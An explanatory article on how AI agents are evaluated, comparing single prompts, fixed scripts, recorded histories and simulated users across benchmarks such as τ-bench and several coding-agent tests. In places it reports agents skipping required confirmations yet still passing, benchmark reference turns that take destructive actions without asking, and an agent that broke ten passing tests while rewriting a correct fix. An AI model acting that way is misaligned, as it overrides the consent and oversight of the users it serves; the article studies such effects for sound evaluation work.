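# Simulated users and scripted prompts in the evaluation of AI agents

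## Single prompts, fixed scripts and simulated users

An AI agent is a language model that can act by calling tools, which are functions its developer has connected to it. It can use them to search a database, edit files, book a flight or cancel an order. Companies test customer-service agents before deploying them, and these tests need someone or something to play the customer. Testers can write the customer's messages in advance, or they can give a second language model a role and a goal and have it respond to what the agent says and does. This second model is called a simulated user. The same agent on the same tasks often gets a different success rate under each method, and sometimes a different rank or safety result.

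Many language-model tests don't involve an agent. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, a survey of benchmark papers, separates models that submit an answer or a finished piece of work from agents, which take actions through tools or in an environment. A model that writes a program is an agent if it also runs the program, reads the error and tries again, but not if it leaves the examiner to run it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*, add memory and planning to the definition, though tools matter most for testing.

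A turn is one message from the user or the agent, together with any tool use that belongs to it. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) instead counts a user's message and the system's reply as one turn, so turn counts from different papers are not always comparable. The trajectory is the full record of one test run: the messages, the tool calls and what the tools returned. The verifier is the automatic check of whether the agent did the task, such as a suite of software tests or a comparison of two databases. The success rate is the share of runs, or of tasks, that pass this check. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls the check a grader and a single run a trial. It runs several trials per task because a model's output varies between runs.

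### Three ways to fix the user's words

The simplest test is the single prompt, which gives the agent the whole task in one message. The agent may then work for a long time with tools that respond to its actions, but no user answers questions or changes the request. Agent benchmarks often took this form when *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed them. Its examples include SWE-bench, where the agent repairs real software, and WebArena, where it carries out tasks on websites.

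A fixed script has several user messages, which the test program sends in order whatever the agent does. The agent responds live, and its earlier replies and actions stay in the conversation. MT-Bench, an early test of chat models, is a small example with 80 two-turn dialogues. A larger one is the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of how well models use tools. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) points out that the leaderboard's script contains no replies to an agent's proposals. A model therefore fails the turn if it checks with the user before it deletes or pays for something. Of the 734 reference turns in the leaderboard's base category, 322 take a destructive action without asking. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a simple rule-based user that answers proposals, the models that ask gained up to four points and the others gained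 nothing.

To test a system on a recorded history, evaluators take a finished dialogue, often one between two people, cut it off at some point and score only the system's next reply. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, describe this procedure and its main drawback. Because every earlier line came from someone else, evaluators can hardly judge whether the system's own replies are consistent with one another. The system also never has to continue the conversation after making a mistake.

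### What makes a test interactive

All of these tests are static, meaning that the agent's choices do not affect later user messages. In an interactive test they do. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, put the distinction formally. Write $q_t$ for what the model receives at turn $t$, $r_t$ for its response, and $h_t$ for the history up to and including $q_t$. A static benchmark is a fixed collection of histories and targets,

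$$\{(h_t, y_t)\}_{t=1}^{N},$$

and the model's score depends on how well it predicts or ranks the target $y_t$ given $h_t$. In an interactive benchmark, the next input comes from a probability distribution that depends on the response:

$$q_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t, r_t).$$

With a simulated user, an agent's clarifying question may bring out a missing constraint, and a bad suggestion may change the course of the conversation. The evaluator therefore scores the whole trajectory.

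The pairs of histories and targets fit recorded histories best. They fit a fixed script slightly less well, because the history comes to include the agent's own responses as the run goes on. The test is still static, because the user's half of the conversation is identical for every agent.

Tool results depend on what the agent has done, even in a single-prompt test. If the agent deletes the wrong file, the file will be missing when the agent next looks for it. A coding test can therefore have an interactive computer environment but a static user. A script differs from a simulated user only in whether the user's messages depend on what the agent does.

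A test with a fixed list of tasks can also be interactive. The evaluator can write every task in advance and start every agent from the same point, but still let the conversation depend on what the agent does. This has become common. Wang mapped 14,767 papers that introduce or update a benchmark. Among those from January to August 2026, about 95% had fixed questions, tasks or starting states, 28.2% had interaction (up from 9.5% in the same months of 2024), and 25.1% had both. For example, Asuka-Bench has 50 fixed web-development tasks but lets the agent revise its work after feedback from a browser-based check. A language model assigned the labels behind these percentages. Interaction here includes feedback from any environment, so the share of papers with a simulated user is presumably much smaller.

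### From booking systems to language models

Simulated users are older than large language models. In the 1990s, engineers building spoken booking systems wanted the systems to learn by trial and error when to ask a question and when to confirm an answer. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) explains that recorded calls were poorly suited to this because they show only how callers responded to the old system, and a new strategy soon leads to situations that nobody recorded. One group was working with around $10^{87}$ possible dialogue states, while a typical annotated collection held about a thousand dialogues. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed simulating the caller with a bigram model, which picks the user's next action from the system's last action alone, $P(a_{u,t} \mid a_{s,t-1})$. Because the model had no memory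 or goal, the simulated user could say it was flying from New York and then give New York as its destination. Later designs gave the user a goal that stays fixed for the whole dialogue. Scheffler and Young mapped out in advance every path a user might take, with some choices left to chance and others determined by the goal, while Pietquin made the probability of each response depend on an explicit goal and memory.

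Of the 20 papers on chat systems that Finch and Choi surveyed in 2020, 16 had people rate replies to recorded dialogues and only two had people talk to the system. In the same year, Takanobu and colleagues compared single-turn scores with whole conversations for systems that complete tasks such as restaurant bookings. They used an agenda-based simulator as the user, a 2007 design that keeps the user's pending actions on a stack and follows handwritten rules. Of two components for tracking what the user wants, TRADE was more accurate than SUMBT on single turns (48.6% against 46.7%), but the system built on TRADE completed fewer dialogues (22.4% against 27.8%). The gaps are small, and noisy labels may explain part of the reversal. Systems also did better with the simulator than with people, and one completed 40.4% of its dialogues in simulation but only 14% with people. Large language models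 then made the handwritten rules unnecessary. Terragni, Filipavicius and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*, prompted GPT-3.5 with a goal and two example dialogues, and *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) describes a similar simulator that talks directly to deployed systems. About 30% of Terragni and colleagues' GPT-3.5 dialogues succeeded, against 83% with the best agenda-based simulator, whose phrasing suited the dialogue system perfectly.

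### A τ-bench task from start to finish

τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues published in June 2024, is the standard example of an agent test with a simulated user. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. GPT-4 simulates the customer, following an instruction that isn't shown to the agent.

In one of the shop tasks, the customer, Yusuf Rossi, has received an order and wants to exchange its mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and its smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB lighting, he will take one with no backlight. According to the instruction, he is also detail-oriented and wants everything settled in one go.

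The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the shop's database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Under a written policy, it must establish who the customer is, and describe any change and get an explicit yes before making it. It can exchange items in an order only once, so it has to find out every item the customer wants to exchange before it calls the exchange tool.

Yao and colleagues print a full run with GPT-4o as the agent. Rossi first says he wants to make a couple of exchanges. The agent asks for his email address, which he would rather not share, and accepts his name and zip code instead. It then asks what he wants to exchange, and he describes only the keyboard. The agent checks the stock, finds that the exact model is unavailable and offers two near matches. Rossi picks the one with no backlight, as his instruction requires. The agent gives him the details,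 he agrees, and the agent makes the exchange.

Then he brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable replacement and he agrees again, but the tool returns an error because the first exchange changed the order's status and it no longer counts as delivered. The agent transfers the case to a human, and the run ends.

The run fails because the reference solution exchanges both items at once, and the final database shows only the keyboard. Yao and colleagues blame the agent, which had the policy and did not follow it. The simulated user also contributed, because it raised the items one at a time when its instruction called for everything in one go. Yao and colleagues respond that real customers do not know a shop's rules either, so the agent has to cope. That seems fair, but the error depended on the sequence in which the user gave the facts. If the agent had received the whole instruction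 as a single prompt, it would have had both items in its prompt before it changed the order.

Two checks make up the score of a run:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}, \qquad r \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the reference solution produces. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. Rossi's task requires no particular information, so only the database counts. In another task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if returning the bottle is the only change it makes and the figures 54.04 and 41.64 appear in its messages. The rest of the conversation can vary,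 so an agent can skip the required confirmation and still pass.

Such a check is fair only if each instruction leads to one correct outcome. A customer with no stated payment preference, for example, might choose a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next, and the final databases would differ even if the agent made no mistakes. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a trial agent on each draft instruction, read the trajectory, edited the wording and repeated the process until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and re-examined those with low success rates.

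Because the simulated user words things differently each time, repeated runs of one task also measure how consistent the agent is. For this Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ separate runs of a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent has done a task $n$ times and succeeded $c$ times, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

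An agent that succeeds in six runs out of eight has a pass^k on that task of 0.75 for $k=1$, about 0.54 for $k=2$, and zero for $k=8$. The older pass@k instead gives the chance of at least one success, which suits a programmer who can throw away failed attempts but not a customer, who gets only one. In the main experiments, the agent ran at temperature 0, the setting at which a model's choice of words is least random, and the simulated user ran at temperature 1, so most of the variation between runs probably began with the user. GPT-4o, the best agent in the 2024 tests, succeeded in 61.2% of single runs in the shop, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Those figures are out of date, but the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, keeps the format and adds a telecom domain in which the simulated user has its own tools. *MUA-RL* (2025) compares this to technical support, where the customer and the agent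 work on the fault together.

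## Why a fixed script stops fitting the conversation

In the τ-bench run, Yusuf Rossi mentioned the thermostat only after the agent had made the one exchange the shop allows. What users say and when they say it depend on the conversation so far, but a fixed script sets both in advance.

Leaving chance aside, the user's next message is a function of the history $h_t$ and the agent's latest response $r_t$:

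$$q_{t+1} = f(h_t, r_t).$$

Someone who writes a script has to imagine how an agent will respond. If $\hat{h}_t$ and $\hat{r}_t$ are the history and response the writer has in mind, the next line of the script is

$$c_{t+1} = f(\hat{h}_t, \hat{r}_t),$$

which is a constant. Every agent receives $c_{t+1}$, including those that did something quite different at turn $t$. The line fits only if $f(h_t, r_t)$ comes to much the same thing, meaning that a real user in this conversation would have said roughly what the script has. So a script suits the agent its writer imagined, and it suits other agents to the extent that they behave like that one.

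Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, treat the user as the agent's environment, the term in reinforcement learning for whatever responds to an agent's actions. The tester wants to know the agent's expected score,

$$\rho(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu_0, \pi, \mathcal{E}}\,[R(h)],$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $\mathcal{E}$ is the user, $\mu_0$ is the distribution of opening messages and $R(h)$ is the score of a finished conversation $h$. A script replaces $\mathcal{E}$ with a user who pays no attention to the agent. The result may be perfectly accurate for that user, but few customers are like that.

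### How quickly the fit runs out

Suppose an agent has a 0.2 probability of departing from the expected course at each turn, and a conversation that departs never returns to it. The script then still fits $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of runs after five turns, and about 11% after ten. If the probability is 0.05 instead, the script still fits about 77% of runs after five turns.

Suppose the two agents are equally capable, and each completes 90% of runs where the script fits and 30% of runs where it doesn't. Over five turns, the first agent scores about 50% and the second about 76%. The gap comes entirely from how closely each agent resembles the one the scriptwriter imagined.

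These numbers are invented, and they overstate the problem because a later message in a real conversation often fits again after a detour. If half of the conversations that are off course return at each turn, the script fits about 71% of all conversations at the fifth turn, though only a third have followed it at every turn.

*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) measured something close to this in conversations where one person asks another about a passage of text. The study put the recorded questions to a model in their original order but kept the model's own answers in the history. In 100 conversations, 23% of the questions stopped making sense. For example, one person had asked for a band's first song, been told its title and then asked "How did it fare?" The model had replied that it couldn't answer the first question, so "it" no longer referred to anything. Such lost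 references made up 44% of the invalid questions. The model is old, but its mistakes didn't cause all of them. In 37% of the lost references, the model had given a different, correct answer to an open question.

### A refund that goes off course

Suppose a tester writes five messages for a customer who wants a refund for a pair of headphones. She asks for the refund, gives her order number, asks for the money to go to her original card, explains that she meant the headphones and not the charging case, and says yes. The tester included the fourth message after once watching an agent pick the wrong item.

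Suppose a better agent takes the same test. It finds the order through the customer's account, so it doesn't need the order number. It asks whether the headphones are faulty, because the shop pays return postage only on faulty goods. The script's next line gives the order number anyway, which leaves the question unanswered. If the agent asks again, the next line is about the card. Some agents will then guess, and others will keep asking.

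The scripted customer then corrects the agent about a charging case the agent never mentioned. The agent may apologise and carry on, or it may look for a charging case and undo a correct refund. The customer's final yes counts as consent to whatever the agent proposed last. If the database ends up wrong, the verifier records a failure, and the score doesn't show that the customer contributed to it. An agent that never asks about the fault has an easier time with the script, even though a real customer might have to pay the postage as a result.

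Replaying recorded sessions with coding agents raises the same problem. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a user who objects that the agent committed a code change too early. If a tester sends the same message to a new agent that hasn't committed anything, the objection refers to something that did not happen.

### What the misfit does to scores

Kim and colleagues tested, for different kinds of user, whether an agent would score higher if it avoided such complaints. They replayed 89 real sessions with two versions of one coding agent, one instructed to repeat the actions the original user had objected to and the other to avoid them. The score was the share of the user's goals the agent met, adjusted for how many messages the user had to send. The careful version should score higher with a user who responds to the agent.

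One of the simulated users came from SWE-Together, an earlier benchmark with a looser script, in which a language model chooses when to send each recorded message but can't change the messages' content or order. With this user, the careful agent won 55.6% of the comparisons, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. In 96% of the replays, the user just accepted the work or told the agent to continue on at least one turn, mostly because no scripted message fitted. With Kim and colleagues' own simulated user, which works from the original user's aims, the careful agent won 66.3%. But two other simulated users with goals and no script did no better than SWE-Together's (55.1% and 50.6%), so freedom to respond isn't enough by itself.

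The scripted user in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard never answers a proposal, and it answers a question only when the script already contains the answer. In two of the four multi-turn categories, something the agent needs is missing at one turn, and the script supplies it at the next, so the agent's first question gets an answer. The script doesn't answer a second question, and the agent fails the item if the reference solution has a tool call at that turn and the agent makes none.

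*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) paired 223 of these items with versions in which nothing was missing. An agent should attempt the change if it has the information and hold back otherwise. Averaged over the two versions, GPT-5.4 made the right choice 80.7% of the time, narrowly the best of seven models. But its official score on the incomplete items was 32.7%, the second worst. When Liu and Han added one line telling it to act and not ask, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, with no detectable change in how well it chose.

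The script only partly explains this. The scorer skips the turn with the missing information, so asking a good question there earns no credit. Of the runs in which a model held back and then failed, about half failed because the model later acted differently from the reference solution. Only 18% failed because the model wrote a message on a later turn when the reference called a tool.

### Recorded histories hide the agent's mistakes

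With a recorded history, the user's message does fit the replies before it, but the tested agent didn't write those replies. An agent that would have wrongly refunded the charging case at the third turn starts the fourth in a conversation where someone else has already chosen the right item. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) compares nine earlier tool-use benchmarks, four of which rely on recorded or annotated dialogues.

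A correct history can also work as a set of examples. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for function calls in conversation, warns that the agent can copy the style of the reference replies, or pick up which call tends to follow which, and that this artificially raises its scores on later turns. In *OmniAssistBench* (2026), which tests models on tasks with video, replacing a model's earlier replies with correct answers could raise its score, but often not by much. The models quickly adopted the short format of the correct answers but made little use of their content.

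In the question-answering study by Li and colleagues, four models scored between 63.2 and 67.7 on word overlap with the reference answers when the history contained the recorded answers, but only between 49.6 and 61.2 when it contained their own. GraphFlow lost the most and dropped in the ranking from just above BERT, a simpler model, to below it. People who talked to both also found GraphFlow slightly less accurate overall (81.0% against 82.6%), although it was clearly better on questions that the passage could answer.

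Scores dropped both because the models had lost the correct history and because some of the questions no longer fitted the conversation. When the researchers automatically repaired questions with lost references, the scores barely changed. This suggests that the models' own wrong answers caused most of the drop, though the repair found only about 72% of the questions with lost references.

Statistical correction can recover some of what a recording leaves out. Jiang and colleagues weight each recorded situation by how much more often the tested agent would reach it than the agents in the recordings did. If $d^{\pi}$ and $d^{\mathcal{D}}$ are the two frequencies, the weight is

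$$\zeta(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)}$$

for a history $s$ and a reply $a$. The lowest achievable squared error grows with the square of this ratio. The method therefore works poorly for an agent that often gets into situations the recordings seldom contain, and those are the ones where a recording misleads most.

For agents, the hidden errors may matter a good deal. A manual analysis in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) links about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) to the agent's own earlier errors. For example, the agent may misjudge its progress based on what it wrote before. These figures are rough because deciding which steps were wrong is subjective in these tasks.

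### The cost of a model's own replies

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) isolates the effect of a model's own replies by holding the user's messages constant. The test used 48 arithmetic word problems, each split into four to nine pieces that the user sent one per turn. The model saw the whole dialogue, including its own replies, in one condition and only the user's messages in the other. At each turn it had to give a final number or state that it needed more information.

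| Model | Solved with its own replies in the history | Solved without them | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 (69%) | 43 of 48 (90%) | 21 points (6 to 35) |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 (85%) | 46 of 48 (96%) | 10 points (0 to 21) |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 (6%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 29 points (15 to 44) |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout is not statistically significant. Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for more information after it had everything. Removing the replies also shortens the prompt and changes where the remaining messages appear in it, so the content of the replies may not account for the whole difference.

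In a second experiment, the user reports changes to a budget, a warehouse's stock or a similar record over 100 turns and asks a question about it each time. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B got about 60% of the first five questions right and about 10% of those after the twentieth turn. When Şenol replaced the history with an exact summary of the current state, accuracy over the whole conversation was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. Like a good recorded history, the summary gives the model a correct past, but it is also far shorter than the dialogue it replaces. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the models' own errors and how much from shortening the dialogue.

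All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They started with finished conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task bit by bit. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041).

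GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 both gained on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149. Function-calling tasks gained 0.223, but coding tasks lost 0.133, presumably because an earlier draft of a program is worth keeping. On tasks with a pass-or-fail score, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of those changes must be ordinary variation between runs, which the researchers controlled for only on the smallest model, Qwen3-14B. Stronger models are evidently still affected by what they said earlier, but on average it hurts them much less than it hurt the models in Şenol's experiments, and sometimes it helps.

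A recorded history can make an agent look worse as well as better, because it may contain mistakes that the agent would not have made itself but may then repeat. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 continue 150 real ChatGPT conversations with the original model's replies in the history. A language model classified about 14% of GPT-5.2's 729 responses as carrying over something unsuitable from those replies. In one example, a user who had received code for one method of plotting data asked for a different method, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old one.

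### Recorded and live histories for agents with tools

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for testing tool-using agents live. Its 1,032 scenarios are built around phone-like tools, and GPT-4o simulates the user. In one, the user wants to send a message while mobile service is off. The agent has to find out whom to message and what to say, discover from the failed tool call that there is no service, turn it on and try again, whereas in a recorded dialogue someone has already made these choices.

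*AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) compared live and recorded conversations as tests of assistants that have to remember facts about a user over a long series of conversations. It tested ten memory designs, all running on GPT-4.1-mini. Each design first talked to a simulated user, then worked from recorded conversations between that user and GPT-4.1. The score runs from 0 for random guessing to 1 for perfect access to the facts. The design that came first in live conversation, at 0.291, came fourth on the recordings, at 0.253, and the design that came fourth in live conversation fell to seventh. Several designs were within 0.02 of each other and the test had only 200 questions, so some of the changes in rank may be noise. Still, anyone using the recordings to choose settings would have chosen differently from someone using the live conversations.

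When Cheng and colleagues compared language models without a special memory system, the ranking stayed mostly the same. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which dropped from third to fifth. GPT-4.1 scored 0.244 both ways, as expected, since the recordings were its own conversations. The memory designs suffered more, probably because what they store depends on how they conduct the conversation.

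*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) proposes a compromise between the two for agents that operate a phone's screen. The evaluation keeps the agent's own reasoning in the history as long as its actions match the reference, and returns to the recorded step when they don't. This makes the history more like the agent's own, but the agent still never has to deal with the results of a wrong action.

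### When a script does no harm

A script is harmless when $f$ gives the same message for every response an agent is likely to make. The user in Şenol's warehouse task reports the next delivery whether or not the agent answered the last question correctly, so writing the messages in advance loses nothing. The same is true for a user who asks a list of separate questions about a document.

Huang and colleagues read 50 real conversations and found three common patterns: questions about a text the user has supplied, a string of loosely related requests, and repeated feedback on one piece of work. A script works fairly well for the first two, but feedback depends on what the agent has produced.

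They also estimate that 36.4% of users' later messages make sense without any of the earlier conversation. This figure is only a rough guide to how often a scripted message would fit. A user may write a complete new request because the last answer was useless, and would not have sent it to a better agent. A message like "now translate that into French" makes no sense without the earlier conversation, but it fits almost any reply.

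## How a simulated user decides what to say next

A simulated user generates each message during the test by calling a language model one or more times after each of the agent's turns. The test's designers choose what information the model is given, what it may say and how much of the agent's work it is shown.

Four benchmarks for coding agents differ in how they control what the simulated user says. The user in *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) can search the agent's files and reveals its requirements one at a time. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds its users from recorded sessions and keeps them silent unless the agent's work gives them a reason to speak. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) fixes which facts the user may mention and how it speaks at each turn, but not which fact it mentions next. In *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu,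 2026), a second model can reject the user's message before the agent sees it.

### The parts of a simulated user

A simulated user has a goal, a store of facts, a rule for releasing them, a persona, a view of the agent's work and a stopping rule. At each turn it picks something to say and then puts it into words:

$$x_t = \text{choose}(g, F, v_t, h_t, r_t), \qquad q_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, p_t, h_t, r_t).$$

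Here $g$ is the goal, $F$ is the store of facts, $v_t$ is what the user sees of the agent's work beyond its reply, and $p_t$ is the persona. The history $h_t$ and the reply $r_t$ are the same as before. The chosen content $x_t$ may be empty, and the stopping rule determines whether there is another message. A single model call often does both steps.

The goal is the outcome the user wants, such as Yusuf Rossi's two exchanges in τ-bench. In coding tests, it usually comes from the task description of an older single-prompt benchmark, and the user measures the agent's work against it. If the user's goal changes but the verifier still checks for the original one, an agent that does what the user asks will fail. This would happen in SWE-DIVE if a user faithfully played the Mind Changer, a role defined as reversing the goal partway through. In the sample conversation that Brehme and colleagues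 print, however, the user only changes its mind about how to fix the bug.

The store of facts contains everything the user could tell the agent. If the agent asks about something that isn't in it, the model playing the user may make up an answer, and the agent will then build the wrong thing. Raghavendra and colleagues instruct their user to say "your call" in that case. A store can also contain too much, because the people who write it often work from the reference solution. The user in SWE-DIVE sees the whole reference solution, and in one run it tells the agent exactly how to index a matrix, so the agent only has to follow the instruction.

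The rule for information release determines what the user reveals next, based on the facts and the state of the conversation. Revealing everything in the first message turns the test back into a single prompt, while holding back too long can make the task impossible. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label the causes of failure in SWE-INTERACT runs, and about 12% of the labels were for a requirement that the user never mentioned. In one case, the user asked for a function that checks a web address against a list of permitted hosts. The tests also called the function without a list and required it to use a default one, but the agent had no way of knowing this.

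The persona determines how the user speaks and reacts. It is hard to separate from information release, since a model told to be terse will probably also leave things out. When Raghavendra and colleagues replaced their persona with a neutral one, they also removed the release rules and the example dialogues. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent then averaged 3.6 exchanges, down from 6.9, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the persona.

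A simulated user may see only the agent's messages, as Rossi does. In a coding task, such a user has to believe the agent when it reports that everything works. A user who sees much more may know things no developer would. In UserSWE, the user learns the results of hidden tests after every turn. In one run, the draft of its next message contained details of the test system, so a second model reduced the draft to a problem a user could have noticed, that a saved name still had "Mr." in it.

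The stopping rule ends the conversation when the user is satisfied, the tests pass, the agent submits its work or the turns run out. In SWE-INTERACT, the agent can submit too early. In most of its runs, Kimi K2.6 submitted after the first correction, before the user had raised its other requirements.

A SWE-DIVE run shows how a simulated user can do harm by continuing after the task is solved. The task was to fix a bug in astropy, a library for astronomers, and the agent did so in the first turn with the same one-line change as the reference solution. The user had that solution in its instructions and was playing a role that keeps requests vague. It replied that the change "might help with simple cases" and asked whether it covered every combination. The agent then rewrote much of the calculation and broke ten tests that had passed before, and the user approved the result.

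### How developers talk to coding agents

Designers can invent these parts or base them on records of real users. SWE-INTERACT and SWE-DIVE take their personas from a dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*, and 48 of SWE-Together's 109 tasks come from sessions in the same dataset. The sessions come from developers who had installed a tool that records their work with coding agents and publishes the record alongside their code. The first release, in April 2026, had almost 6,000 sessions, and the September release has more than three times as many, from 707 repositories.

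In the September data, developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% if interruptions while the agent was working are included. In the April data, the corresponding rates were 39% and 44%. Brehme and colleagues cite SWE-chat for a rate of 41%, which matches neither release. The September rates cover only sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Pushback can be a correction ("you changed the wrong file"), a rejection ("undo that") or a report that something still doesn't work. The agent isn't always at fault, because the label also covers developers who supply a fact they had left out or change the requirements halfway through.

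A small language model assigned the labels. On 100 messages with agreed human labels, it correctly distinguished pushback from other messages 79% of the time, while two people who separately labelled 90 messages agreed on 94% of them. Given that much error, the pushback rate is better reported as "about half" than as 50.2%. The rate also varies with the type of work, and was 74% in the cluster of prompts about user interfaces.

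Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so a simulated user that only answers questions would say almost nothing to such an agent. Real developers give most of their input without being asked, after seeing what the agent has done.

Developers also interrupt at particular moments. The tool call that ends Claude Code's planning makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Developers evidently read the plan and stop the agent before it changes any code. The four simulated users can't do this because they speak only after the agent has finished a turn or sent them a message.

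Baumann and colleagues also sorted the sessions by persona. An expert nitpicker has a stable goal and makes precise corrections, a vague requester leaves most decisions to the agent, and a mind changer redirects the work. Expert nitpickers were the most common, accounting for 47% of the sessions in the April release in which the agent wrote practically all the code. On average, developers showed their usual persona in only 74.5% of their sessions, though some of the exceptions must be labelling errors.

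*RealSWE* (2026) compared prompts from SWE-chat with the task descriptions in SWE-bench and found that first requests are much shorter and less structured than benchmark tasks.

These developers chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the recording tool. The tool saves a record only when there is code to save, so sessions in which the developer threw away all of the agent's work are missing. The least happy users are therefore probably underrepresented.

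### SWE-INTERACT: a user who inspects the code

Raghavendra and colleagues took 75 tasks from three single-prompt benchmarks and gave a simulated user the full description of each. They modelled the user on the expert nitpicker who lets the agent write all the code. The simulated user's prompt has four blocks: general rules, a tone (a busy colleague on Slack), a pattern for revealing information, and the task.

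The user opens with a short, vague request and approves any reasonable plan. When the agent reports that it has finished a version, the user receives a snapshot of the changes. It can read and search the agent's workspace with commands such as `git` and `grep`, but it cannot run tests or edit files. It then raises one problem, gives the exact form it wants and waits for the next version. Before approving, it must check the task description for any visible feature that has not appeared in the code or in its own feedback.

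In one task, the user asks for a way to carry several independent data streams over one network connection and leaves the internal design to the agent. The user accepts the agent's plan with one correction, about what the constructor should return. After the first version, it objects one at a time to the configuration settings, the names of the usage counters, and the function that opens a stream, then asks for a missing method. The neutral user gives the full specification at the start and approves the first version with "Looks good, ship it."

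The prompt describes this user as lazy, but the user is very thorough. When GPT-5.5 played the part, it ran 90 to 120 commands per run with three of the five agents. Few busy developers would check an agent's work that closely, so the simulated user can tell the agent about mistakes that a real developer would have missed.

### SWE-Together: a user rebuilt from a recording

Wu, Zhao and colleagues started from 11,260 recorded sessions and kept 109 in which they could restore the code, identify what the user wanted and check the outcome. Each test opens with the original user's first message. A language model extracts the user's aims and constraints from the rest of the session, and the conditions under which the user spoke up.

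After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user receives this analysis, a summary of what the agent has just done, and a record of its own earlier decisions. It then chooses one of five actions: stay silent, ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or ask the agent to look at something outside the conversation. The default is to stay silent, in which case the agent gets a neutral message to continue and the user keeps the unused request for later.

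Suppose the original user complained that the agent had fixed a bug without adding a test. The missing test is the trigger, so if a new agent writes the test without being asked, the simulated user doesn't complain.

Kim and colleagues treated this user as a looser kind of script, but its wording can vary, and its content can drift as a result. Wu, Zhao and colleagues therefore check how much of the original user's intent the simulated user expresses. With seven agents, it expressed between 71% and 74%, weighted by how well it conveyed each request. Some of the shortfall is presumably harmless, because the agent had already done what the user would have asked for. The rest consists of requests that the agent should have received but didn't.

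The design also has trouble when an agent makes a mistake the original agent never made. The recording contains no complaint about that mistake, so the simulated user has to improvise a way to redirect the agent or let the mistake pass.

### UserSWE: fixed facts, changing manner

Wu, Luo and colleagues sum up their approach as "freeze the agenda and not the wording." For each of 72 tasks, they prepare a small pool of facts before any agent runs. The pool contains a clear and a vague description of the symptom, a correct idea about the cause, and a plausible but wrong one. In 22 tasks there is a second, related bug with its own set of facts, which the user brings up only after the agent has fixed the first. A check removes any names that exist only in the reference solution, and a person reviews every task to see whether the pool gives the agent enough information.

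In the example used to illustrate the personas, a program exports dates a day early because it converts the time zone twice. A clear user reports, "Exported dates are one day early." A vague one says, "The export looks off." Either may add a theory about the cause, which makes eight personas in all.

| Theory about the cause | What the user adds | Reaction when the agent disagrees | Sessions opening this way, clear symptom | Sessions opening this way, vague symptom |
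|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Keeps describing symptoms | 52.98% | 22.93% |
| Correct | "Timezone converted twice?" | Gives way to a better explanation | 19.03% | 0.91% |
| Off-target | "Maybe the template?" | Drops the theory if the agent gives a reason | 0.90% | 0.20% |
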